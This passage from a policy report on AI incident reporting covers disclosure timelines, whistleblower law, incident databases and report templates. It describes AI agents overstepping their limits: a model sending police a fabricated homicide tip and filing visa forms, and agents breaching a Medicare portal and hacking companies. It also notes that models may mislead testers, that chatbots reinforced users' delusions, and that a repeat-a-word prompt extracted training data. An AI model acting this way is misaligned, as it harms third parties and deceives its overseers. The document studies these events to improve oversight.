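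*President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House memo that followed on 7 December. The memo gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report cyber threats and incidents, including those that no law requires them to disclose. Agencies must also review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

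This is much less certain than what the FAA offers. A pilot can read the four conditions before deciding whether to file, while an AI company knows only that agencies will propose something. Twelve months of relief may also be too short, because an investigation or lawsuit can begin years after the event. And a federal memo does not stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing.

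An older protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, may soon expire. It shields companies from liability for sharing certain information about cyber threats. Stan writes that its protections lapsed in January 2026, but a law approved on 2 September set the Act's expiry at 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), so Congress seems to have revived it for about three months. Even when in force, the Act suits reports of attacks by outsiders better than a developer's report of its own model's misbehaviour. A company deciding in December whether to report such misbehaviour would be wise to assume that it had little protection.

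### Three clocks in the disclosures of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had escaped their limits, "often weeks or months after they occurred" (The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). They disclosed some of these cases only after independent researchers had found the activity. Judging these delays fairly requires distinguishing when the event happened, when the company detected it and when it notified somebody. Hoefer makes a similar point about one of Anthropic's cases.

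That case began on 18 July. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police told reporters that the tip had been flagged as spam and never reached investigators, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)).

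Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. It took about ten weeks to detect the tip and at most about two more to report it, so most of the delay was a failure of monitoring. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have shortened the time between detection and reporting by a few days, but would not have made detection any faster. Protection from lawsuits would not have helped either, because Anthropic could not have reported the tip before detecting it.

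The 20 visa applications also went unreported for months. The model filed one in May and the other 19 in August, and the State Department learned of the first about five months after it was filed.

OpenAI's delay in Australia was different because the company already knew that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company had chosen to finish its internal investigation first. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule on early notification would have helped here. A short first message, marked as provisional, would have let Australian officials check their own records while OpenAI continued its investigation.

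Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. This delay is not directly comparable with OpenAI's month, which ended with a message to the victim, because a company can warn its victims promptly without informing the public. Using an outside laboratory adds another difficulty, because the laboratory might see the event first and assume that Google will report it. A contract for such tests should say who must notify the victims, and by when.

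These cases show why "notification" needs a named recipient. Victims need to know first so they can look for damage. A government agency needs to know soon afterwards so it can warn others who may be at risk. The public can often wait a little longer, particularly if the weakness hasn't been fixed. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic left the names of the organisations concerned out of its October report because some of them had asked it to, but it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

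Anthropic's disclosures are the best evidence from 2026 for voluntary reporting. The police had a message that their systems treated as spam, and the State Department had 20 incomplete forms. Neither was likely to work out that an AI model under test was responsible, so without Anthropic's report the public would probably never have known. The disclosures also led Anthropic to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and it has since revised its evaluation process, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports.

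This evidence is limited because Anthropic published its report after the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents had put every developer under scrutiny, and it might have disclosed less without that scrutiny. No one outside the companies can tell how many similar events they have not disclosed. If companies gave the dates when each incident happened, was detected and was reported, readers could at least see whether a delay came from poor monitoring or from reluctance to report.

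### Researchers who find flaws

Outside researchers discovered the activity of OpenAI's agents at RubyGems from traces the agents had left there, without needing OpenAI's cooperation. Researchers who test a company's model directly are in a weaker position, because the company's terms of service may forbid attacks on its safeguards, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

Software security has a long-established procedure for such findings, called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately, the company confirms and repairs the flaw, and the researcher publishes after an agreed period, often 90 days. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact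 details. The researchers followed coordinated disclosure, telling OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and publishing 90 days later, on 28 November.

Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay researchers for the flaws they report. These programmes were first designed for conventional security faults, such as a way to read another user's files. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, so a researcher who found dangerous medical advice would have earned nothing. Developers have since added bounties for jailbreaks. In 2024, for example, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. But researchers tend to look for the flaws that companies choose to pay for, and few bounties cover evidence that a chatbot treats women's symptoms less seriously than men's.

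Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting AI flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect researchers who act in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to everyone it concerns. Such a body matters more for AI than for most software, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats those of others. Without one, a researcher might have to contact ten companies and negotiate a separate publication date with each.

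*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, written the year before by some of the same researchers, set out the protection in more detail. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue over research that follows its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour protects researchers from losing their accounts for that research, and many would face an account ban long before legal action. Both promises bind only the company that makes them. A prosecutor, or a third party whose data the researcher exposed, could still take legal action, so researchers still have reason to want protection in law.

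Companies object that a safe harbour would shelter attackers who call themselves researchers when caught. The usual answer is to attach conditions that distinguish researchers from people who sell the method, such as reporting promptly, avoiding other people's data and keeping the method private for 90 days. The FAA likewise requires a report within 10 days, so that a pilot cannot wait to see whether anyone noticed the mistake.

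*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of flaw reporting for a language model at the DEF CON hacker convention. In August 2024, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an openly published model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The organisers set no fixed list of flaws. A panel from OLMo's safety programme read the submissions and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's public documentation, which describes its purpose, abilities and hazards.

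As with stroke-detection software, one wrong answer from a chatbot does not prove a defect, so the organisers judged reports against the model's documentation. Suppose a model is documented as refusing 95% of dangerous requests. If a researcher makes 200 varied dangerous requests and the model complies with 60, it has refused only 70%, and either the model or the documentation needs to change. This kind of evidence makes reports easier to judge, but producing it takes more skill and time.

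The DEF CON exercise took place under favourable conditions. The developer had agreed to it, the participants were unusually skilled, and anyone could inspect the model. The exercise showed that a developer can run an open-ended flaw programme with a panel and a modest procedure. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, whose makers have more to lose from a published flaw, or about today's agents, which can do damage while a researcher is testing them.

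### Employees and whistleblowing

Employees can see warning signs that never reach outsiders. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. A colleague who disagreed with such a decision could raise it with a manager, but if that failed, telling anyone else would put their job at risk. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that risk.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a violation of SB 53 itself or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe the information and may take it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person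 who used it and tell their directors about disclosures at least quarterly.

If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps the employee because an employer can nearly always cite another reason for a dismissal.

The protection has three large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer working on the billing system who notices a problem may have no claim. It also excludes contractors. And a danger counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. An employee worried about models reaching the open internet in June would have struggled to show such a risk. The second ground may be more useful in practice, because a large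 developer that ignores its own published safety framework violates the law even if nobody is in danger.

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects many more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. A worker can also go straight to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive protects people who go to the press in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

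The directive covers breaches of EU law, so an employee who reports a worrying but lawful event has little protection. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which makes it hard for an employee to know whether a company's silence about a similar event would be a breach. The directive partly solves this problem by protecting people who had reasonable grounds to believe they were reporting a breach, even if they turn out to be wrong. A harder problem to fix is that most staff of the leading American developers work in the United States, where a European court can do little about a dismissal.

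Anonymity gives employees limited protection. If only four people knew about a failed test, the employer can make a good guess at who reported it. NASA's method of removing names works poorly for employees for the same reason it works poorly for companies.

In a dispute in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluation group METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's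 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared. A company may have good reason to withhold some details, such as the weaknesses of a security system, even from an evaluator who asks for them. But a rule about sensitive information can also be so broad that any frank conversation breaks it.

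SB 53's whistleblower clause might not help the researchers even if their account is entirely correct, because it lists who may receive a protected disclosure, and a private evaluator such as METR is not on the list. The law protects an employee who goes to the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk better than one who answers an evaluator's routine question, although answering the routine question is more likely to uncover a problem early. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list. In the meantime, companies can write down what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission, and show the evaluator that rule.

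## Taking reports from the public

Members of the public, unlike employees who report a failed test, rarely risk losing their jobs by reporting harm from an AI system. They also see what happens after a chatbot gives an answer or a hiring tool makes a decision. But they usually know little about the system, and few offices take their reports. Most of these reports enter a permanent record only after a journalist has written about them.

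### Two databases run by editors

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a published account, and an editor then decides whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to answer. Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system in it? Did the system help to cause the harm? Was there real harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essentials? To answer the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

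Suppose a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. An editor creates an incident record and attaches the article. If a regulator opens an inquiry a month later and ten more outlets cover it, editors add those reports to the same record, so heavy coverage does not inflate the number of incidents. The editors do not investigate, so they write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in titles where the facts are in dispute.

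By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached incident 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), about three times the 547 incidents listed as of September 2023. Editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 101 between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025).

The increase is weak evidence that harm is rising, because the count depends heavily on what the editors look for. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against treating the batch as a representative sample of the world, which would imply that a tenth of all AI incidents happen in Kosovo.

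The editors, Atherton and McGregor, expect the opposite bias in the collection as a whole. They write that it probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It probably under-represents harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like ordinary administration. They also caution against judging a company's safety by its number of incidents, since a company with many products will appear more often.

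The second database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. Dixon and Frase (2024) explain in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that contributors find media reports or receive them from the public, then take each one through six steps: detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish. Contributors judge reports by relevance, impact, credibility and volume. The repository had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023.

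As quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". Taken strictly, this definition excludes harm that builds up slowly and harm that nobody has publicised. The repository also accepts "controversies", which gives its editors some room to include slower problems. Dixon and Frase argue that reporting to both databases is voluntary, so nobody can know how much is missing, and that the two classify harm so differently that researchers struggle to compare or combine them.

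### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models instead of editors, unlike the other two. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events", about 1,000 of which involve AI. A small OpenAI model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label given to most of its articles. For example, the monitor relabels an incident as a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.

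The monitor had collected about 17,000 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. But the total includes many reports of harm that hasn't happened. Of the 16 newest entries on the OECD's *AIM* page then, eight were hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job cuts and a debate about whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin.

Grouping articles into events also causes errors. One entry combined the Hugging Face break-in with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. Two others, a day apart, seem to describe the same announcement by Anthropic about hostile users. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. The four-day limit suits a car crash better than a death that leads to a lawsuit months later.

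The OECD acknowledges that published cases are probably only a subset of all incidents, and it does not verify the articles' claims. It is still developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, so for now they cannot get an incident into the monitor unless a news outlet covers it.

### Complaints to government

Consumer agencies accept complaints that no journalist has seen. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes them through a website and shares them with other law-enforcement bodies. It received about 6.5 million in 2024, on subjects from identity theft to gym contracts. The FTC looks for patterns that might justify a case, but does not verify or resolve individual complaints.

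In 2025 the magazine WIRED used a public-records request to obtain all 200 FTC complaints that mentioned ChatGPT and were filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary problems, such as subscriptions that people could not cancel. Seven alleged that ChatGPT had brought on delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis. Several complainants went to the FTC because they could not reach anybody at OpenAI. Seven complaints are easy to miss among the millions the FTC receives unless somebody searches for them, and a search for "ChatGPT" would not find a complaint that mentions only "the chatbot".

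In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) points out that governments have never tracked software harms the way the US Consumer Product Safety Commission tracks dangerous goods. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expects companies to resist any such scheme because they fear lawsuits. For the same reason, companies rarely share the complaints and bug reports they receive, which are probably the largest collection of reports from the public about AI.

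California has a reporting channel specifically for AI. Members of the public, like developers, can confidentially report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Under SB 53, the Office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The law doesn't require the Office's yearly summary to cover incidents it hasn't reviewed, so an unreviewed report from the public could be left out of the statistics.

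The portal also uses SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A parent whose child died after months of conversation with a chatbot would struggle to fit the death into any of its four categories. The legislature had some reason to write that the state "may" review public reports, since an open web form will attract spam and billing complaints. A duty to screen every public report briefly, and to review in full those that pass, would address that problem at modest cost. NASA's analysts already screen about 100,000 aviation reports a year.

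### How the danger of long chatbot conversations came to light

The best example of what public reports can do began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion app whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. During 2025 similar accounts emerged about ChatGPT, which most people used as a general assistant.

Users and their families noticed the harms first. In March 2025, when Sam Altman was receiving emails about ChatGPT's revelations, a mother in Utah complained to the FTC. She said ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. Her complaint was one of the seven that WIRED found, and the public learned of it seven months later, in October.

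Around the time of OpenAI's late April update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, people on Reddit began comparing stories about partners and relatives who believed ChatGPT was sharing cosmic truths with them. Rolling Stone reported on these stories in early May. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, started a support group, the Human Line Project, which collected more accounts.

In June the New York Times published a longer investigation. Its journalists had been getting messages from people who believed they had uncovered hidden knowledge and had been told by ChatGPT to alert the press. The investigation described Eugene Torres, who had come to believe that the world was a simulation. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that could explain this. It also described Alexander Taylor, who had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Taylor became convinced that OpenAI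 had killed a character he had been talking to through ChatGPT, and police shot him dead during the crisis that followed.

On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI after finding months of conversations on his phone. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody stepped in. OpenAI made its admission about its safeguards in long conversations the same day. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. Later that month the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 mental-health crises, in which nine people went to hospital and three died.

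On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates based on its own traffic. In a given week, it estimated, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups may overlap. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the 0.07% to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, which makes the total look much smaller than OpenAI's separate figures suggest.

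OpenAI already had these conversations, and the emails, articles and lawsuits gave it a reason to search them. These reports succeeded in a different way from the April complaints about flattery, which led to a correction within days. This time, about seven months passed between the first known complaints and the first published measurement, because families were describing something that happened slowly and in private.

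### What companies and regulators changed

OpenAI added reminders to take breaks in August 2025 and parental controls in September, including alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. In October it reported that an updated model's answers fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often in conversations about mental health. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work. But clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the improvement is measured against a standard that experts apply differently. The test is also OpenAI's own, and it does not measure how many fewer people came to harm.

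Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025. McGregor mentions that the company later settled a case over a teenager's suicide. A settlement compensates the family but does not establish what caused the death.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It is unclear whether the complaints in the FTC's files prompted the order, because press coverage was also intense by then. In October California adopted another law, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

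The number of referrals will need careful interpretation. A company that recognises few of its users in danger will report fewer referrals and look better than one that recognises most of them, just as carmakers look better when they hear about few of their crashes.

### Separating the harm from its alleged cause

Some of this is well documented and some of it is not.

| Claim | Main evidence | What remains open |
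|---|---|---|
| Chatbots encouraged delusions or failed to direct people to help | Saved conversations | How typical the published excerpts are |
| Users died or needed hospital care | Official records, families, reporters | Little |
| The conversations caused these outcomes | The timing and content of the conversations | What would have happened without them |
| Many users are in distress | OpenAI's estimates | Whether the chatbot made them better or worse |

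The third claim is the hardest to establish. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company said that he had thought about suicide long before using ChatGPT and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents point to other things it told him. Both sides could be right about what the logs contain, because a system can recommend a helpline and later make things worse.

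A few dozen cases collected by journalists cannot show that the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users has risen. At roughly the worldwide rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 of its 800 million users would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have discussed suicide with it. The cases can still be evidence that the chatbot gave responses in particular conversations that any clinician would recognise as dangerous, which is enough to justify fixing it.

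Experiments have so far produced more evidence on dependence than on psychosis. In a trial published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

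Public reports record the harm a product does but not the benefit that might offset it. People who believe a chatbot talked them out of suicide, for example, have nowhere to report it and no reason to. Such benefits do not excuse a dangerous answer, but regulators cannot tell from public reports alone whether a product does more harm than good.

### Helping people to report

The families in these cases knew that a chatbot was involved, but many people harmed by AI don't know that it played a part. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns Eightfold AI, whose hiring tools allegedly scored job applicants in secret. A rejected applicant has no reason to suspect a score that nobody mentioned. Telling people when software has helped to make a decision about them, and including an address for complaints in the same message, would help most. Agencies can also accept reports from people who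 only suspect that AI was involved. The AI Incident Database cannot easily do this because its editors need a source that establishes that AI was involved.

Even people who know about the AI system can rarely see its records. The Raines found their son's conversations because they could open his phone, but other families may be locked out. Users can save their chats, while someone refused a loan by an automated system usually has only a letter. Companies could make it easy to export a conversation and attach it to a complaint, and a rule on access for next of kin would help after a death.

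People may also not know where to report. An American whose relative is losing touch with reality during chats with a bot could try the company, the FTC, the state's attorney general, the AI Incident Database or a newspaper, and none of them is obviously right. Someone in California might find the state's portal, which isn't meant for this kind of case. With a single public form that forwards each report to the right office, people wouldn't need to know how government divides its work. A "report harm" button inside the product would help even more people, but only if the company had to pass on the reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is little research on how to help people without technical knowledge report harms.

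### Skewed news and false reports

Databases that rely on news reports record the harms that journalists choose to cover. The press will report a teenager's death, but probably not a chatbot that gives thousands of pensioners slightly wrong advice about their benefits. Newspapers may also never name a small firm's product that does the same harm as ChatGPT. News interest changes over time too, and coverage can fade while the harm continues. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and shows that some gained attention relative to the rest, while others came and went or declined.

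Atherton's work on Kosovo shows that searching local outlets in the local language reduces this bias. The search uncovered a series of cases that hardly anyone abroad had noticed. Such targeted searches also distort the counts, but that is acceptable in an archive meant to show what kinds of harm occur. Editors could make the results easier to interpret by labelling the incidents that came from a targeted search.

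Public reports can also be false. A competitor could invent complaints, or an online group could send the same one a thousand times. People may sincerely blame AI for something a person did, or call a genuine video fake. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to open every source, to check that it says AI was involved, and not to rely on detection software alone. If later evidence undermines a case, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors should revise or remove the record.

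This checking takes time. The database dates one case, in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt, to 28 March 2025, but editors added it between May and July 2026. A delay of more than a year does little damage to a historical record but would make an early-warning system useless. An agency could do both jobs by reading reports immediately and publishing them only after checking. It should also count separate people and events rather than submissions, so that a thousand copies of one complaint count as one.

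Requiring proof before accepting a report would be a mistake. The mother in Utah could not have proved that ChatGPT caused her son's delusions, but her complaint was valuable because it described something worth investigating.

### Harms that no single person can see

Some harms, like bias in stroke-detection software, show up only across many people, so public reports would miss them even with better forms and faster editors. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of medical questions written in standard English and 4% of the same questions written in a dialect. To find the difference, somebody has to ask the same questions in both. With 2,000 questions in each, the expected result is 40 refusals in standard English and 80 in the dialect, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

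Even then, the finding would not become an incident in the AI Incident Database. Its editors class a statistical disparity as an "issue" until they can identify the events behind it. This keeps the incident list consistent, but it means that a harm spread over a million people counts for less than a single wrongful arrest. Watchdog groups and researchers can partly make up for this by running such tests and by pooling individual complaints, as the Human Line Project did.

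Gomez and colleagues applied eight criteria to ten real and constructed cases to see whether the criteria would have led officials to act. Psychological harm from chatbots met the criteria only because they let many minor interactions with a common cause count together. SB 53 has no such provision, since its threshold is a "single incident", but EU rules already require banks to add up related computer failures.

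For harms that continue without a clear beginning, they propose borrowing banks' approach to fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot company might likewise track the share of users who show signs of psychosis. If that share rose from 0.07% to 0.10% around the release of a new model, about 240,000 more people a week among 800 million users would be showing signs, and the company would have reason to investigate at once.

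A tolerance would first need a common definition of the harm. Anthropic found "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, and the share had risen between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI's measure overlaps with Anthropic's but differs from it, so nobody can say which company's users are worse off. A tolerance also treats the starting level as normal. If a product was already hurting people when the measurements began, a steady rate would raise no alarm, and outsiders would still have to argue that the level was too high.

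### Open models and agents

All of these measurements depend on a company that holds the conversations. The developer of an open-weight model holds no conversations, because it publishes the model for anyone to run on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, October 2026), by two researchers at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, starts from this problem. It responds to New York's RAISE Act, which, like California's law, places its duties on the developers of the largest models.

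In a June 2026 demonstration, researchers at the University of Toronto used freely available models to power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next and adapts as it goes. No frontier developer would have seen it happen. By early 2026, people had also downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments.

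Matias and Zhang conclude that a threshold based on computing power picks out the wrong systems. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. Everyone along the chain, including the businesses that deploy a model, would report, and an independent infrastructure would make reporting easy. They also want strict rules on conflicts of interest, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason not to report. They argue that training that rewards a model for good results can also reward it for misleading testers and investigators, so a model's own account of what it did is a weak basis for a report.

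Outsiders were the first to disclose both the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents, which supports the case for listening to them. But those outsiders had unusual technical skill, unlike the Philadelphia police, whose systems classified an AI agent's false tip as spam.

An ordinary business hit by an AI-driven worm would be in a similar position. It would see locked files or strange network traffic, with no sign of which model was responsible or whether a model was involved. A public channel for reports about agents would therefore have to accept raw evidence, such as server logs, from people who cannot explain it, and would need staff able to compare logs from different victims. The staff could warn other organisations about the weakness the worm was exploiting, which would be useful even if nobody identified the model, but they could not withdraw an open model that thousands of people had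 already copied.

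## Designing the report form and preserving the evidence

A report form has to collect what each party knows without asking so much that they give up. A business hit by a worm may have server logs that it cannot explain, and a patient who took a chatbot's bad advice may have only a memory of the answer. The provider has the conversation but often doesn't know that anybody was hurt. Much of the best evidence never reaches the form because it stays in the provider's logs, which the provider may delete within weeks.

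### How much to ask for

The first person to read a report needs to know what happened, when and where, which AI system was involved, who was harmed and how to reach the reporter. That is usually enough to decide whether an event deserves a closer look, but finding the cause takes far more information. Sidhu and colleagues note that people disagree about whether reports should support causal analysis or only flag events for investigation.

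Each extra question on a form reduces the number of reports. Suppose 1,000 people open a form after a chatbot has harmed them, and the same new fault caused 30 of these cases. If 60% of people finish a two-minute form, the agency can expect about 18 reports of the fault. If 10% finish a thirty-minute form, it can expect three, which are easy to mistake for coincidence. People who finish a long form probably have more time, education or legal help than the rest, so their reports would also be less representative of everyone harmed.

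Very short reports can be useless, like the medical-device reports that were too vague to show whether AI had played a part. An agency can avoid much of this problem by asking for little at first but including a way to contact the reporter, so that its staff can telephone the few people whose reports matter most, as NASA's analysts do with pilots. In *AI Incidents* (2025), CSET suggests a full form for companies and a shorter one for the public, covering essentials such as what happened, the AI system and the circumstances.

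### What the templates contain

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's template, which has 29 fields selected from 88 candidates in four existing systems. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 add details that those ten leave out. Only seven fields are mandatory. CSET offers a list of components that regulators can turn into a form.

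The European Commission has two reporting templates. It published the one for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The one for high-risk systems is a draft. Sidhu and colleagues added their own template in July 2026.

| | Perset and colleagues, for the OECD | CSET | Commission, for general-purpose models | Sidhu and colleagues |
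|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence, optional | Start and end | Start and end, or best estimates | Start, detection and end |
| AI system | Name and version, optional | Technical documents on the system, model and training data | Model involved | Model name and version, required |
| Harm | Type and severity, required | Type and seven severity factors | Harm and victims | Type and affected parties, required |
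| Cause | Link between system and incident, required | Technical and other factors | Chain of events, then root cause | Suspected factors, required |
| Response so far | Optional | Included | Included | No field in the initial and follow-up form |
| Found only here | Steps to reproduce the incident; licence terms | Whether people could opt out; whether the harm can be undone | Advice to the authorities; related near misses | Whether the report is a first, follow-up or final one |

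The draft template for high-risk systems has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data on the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues describe a Commission form that identifies a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. They don't specify which of the two templates this is, but it is probably the one for high-risk systems, since a hospital scanner is more likely to have a serial number than a chatbot is.

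The European Commission wants its incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework wherever possible. It still has time to adjust the draft because, according to Latvia's central bank, the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The OECD's choice of mandatory fields is strange. A reporter has to attach supporting material and choose a severity on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster", but may omit the date, the country and the name of the AI system. A patient who has closed the chat window may have nothing to attach, and an agency can do little with a report about an unnamed system. However, Perset and colleagues allow other bodies to make more fields mandatory.

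Sidhu and colleagues require the model's name and version, which a pharmacy's customer has no way of knowing. It would be better to require the name of the website or product the person used and let the company identify the model.

### From first notice to final account

In the first days after an incident, nobody can know the root cause, the final number of people affected or whether the harm will be permanent. Sidhu and colleagues suggest making the fields for these optional or leaving them for later reports. The end date could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A patient may still be in hospital weeks after the fix, so a form needs both dates.

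Staged reporting asks for different facts at different times. Under the Commission's template for general-purpose models, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and any advice to the authorities. The root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses, can come later. A provider that lacks one of the early facts must record that it is missing, according to act legal. The updates and final report then fill the gaps within the deadlines in the Code of Practice.

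The agency also has to recognise when several documents concern the same event. Sidhu and colleagues propose that it give the first report a number, which the reporter would quote in every later one. Each report would also be labelled as initial, follow-up or final. act legal notes that one would expect the Commission's template to have a clear field for this. Without one, an official who receives eight documents about one break-in could count them as several incidents.

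The agency should keep every version of a report instead of overwriting the old one. If a provider first estimates that three people received a dangerous answer and later finds that 400 did, the agency learns from the two versions how far to trust that provider's early estimates.

### Leaving room for harms that nobody expected

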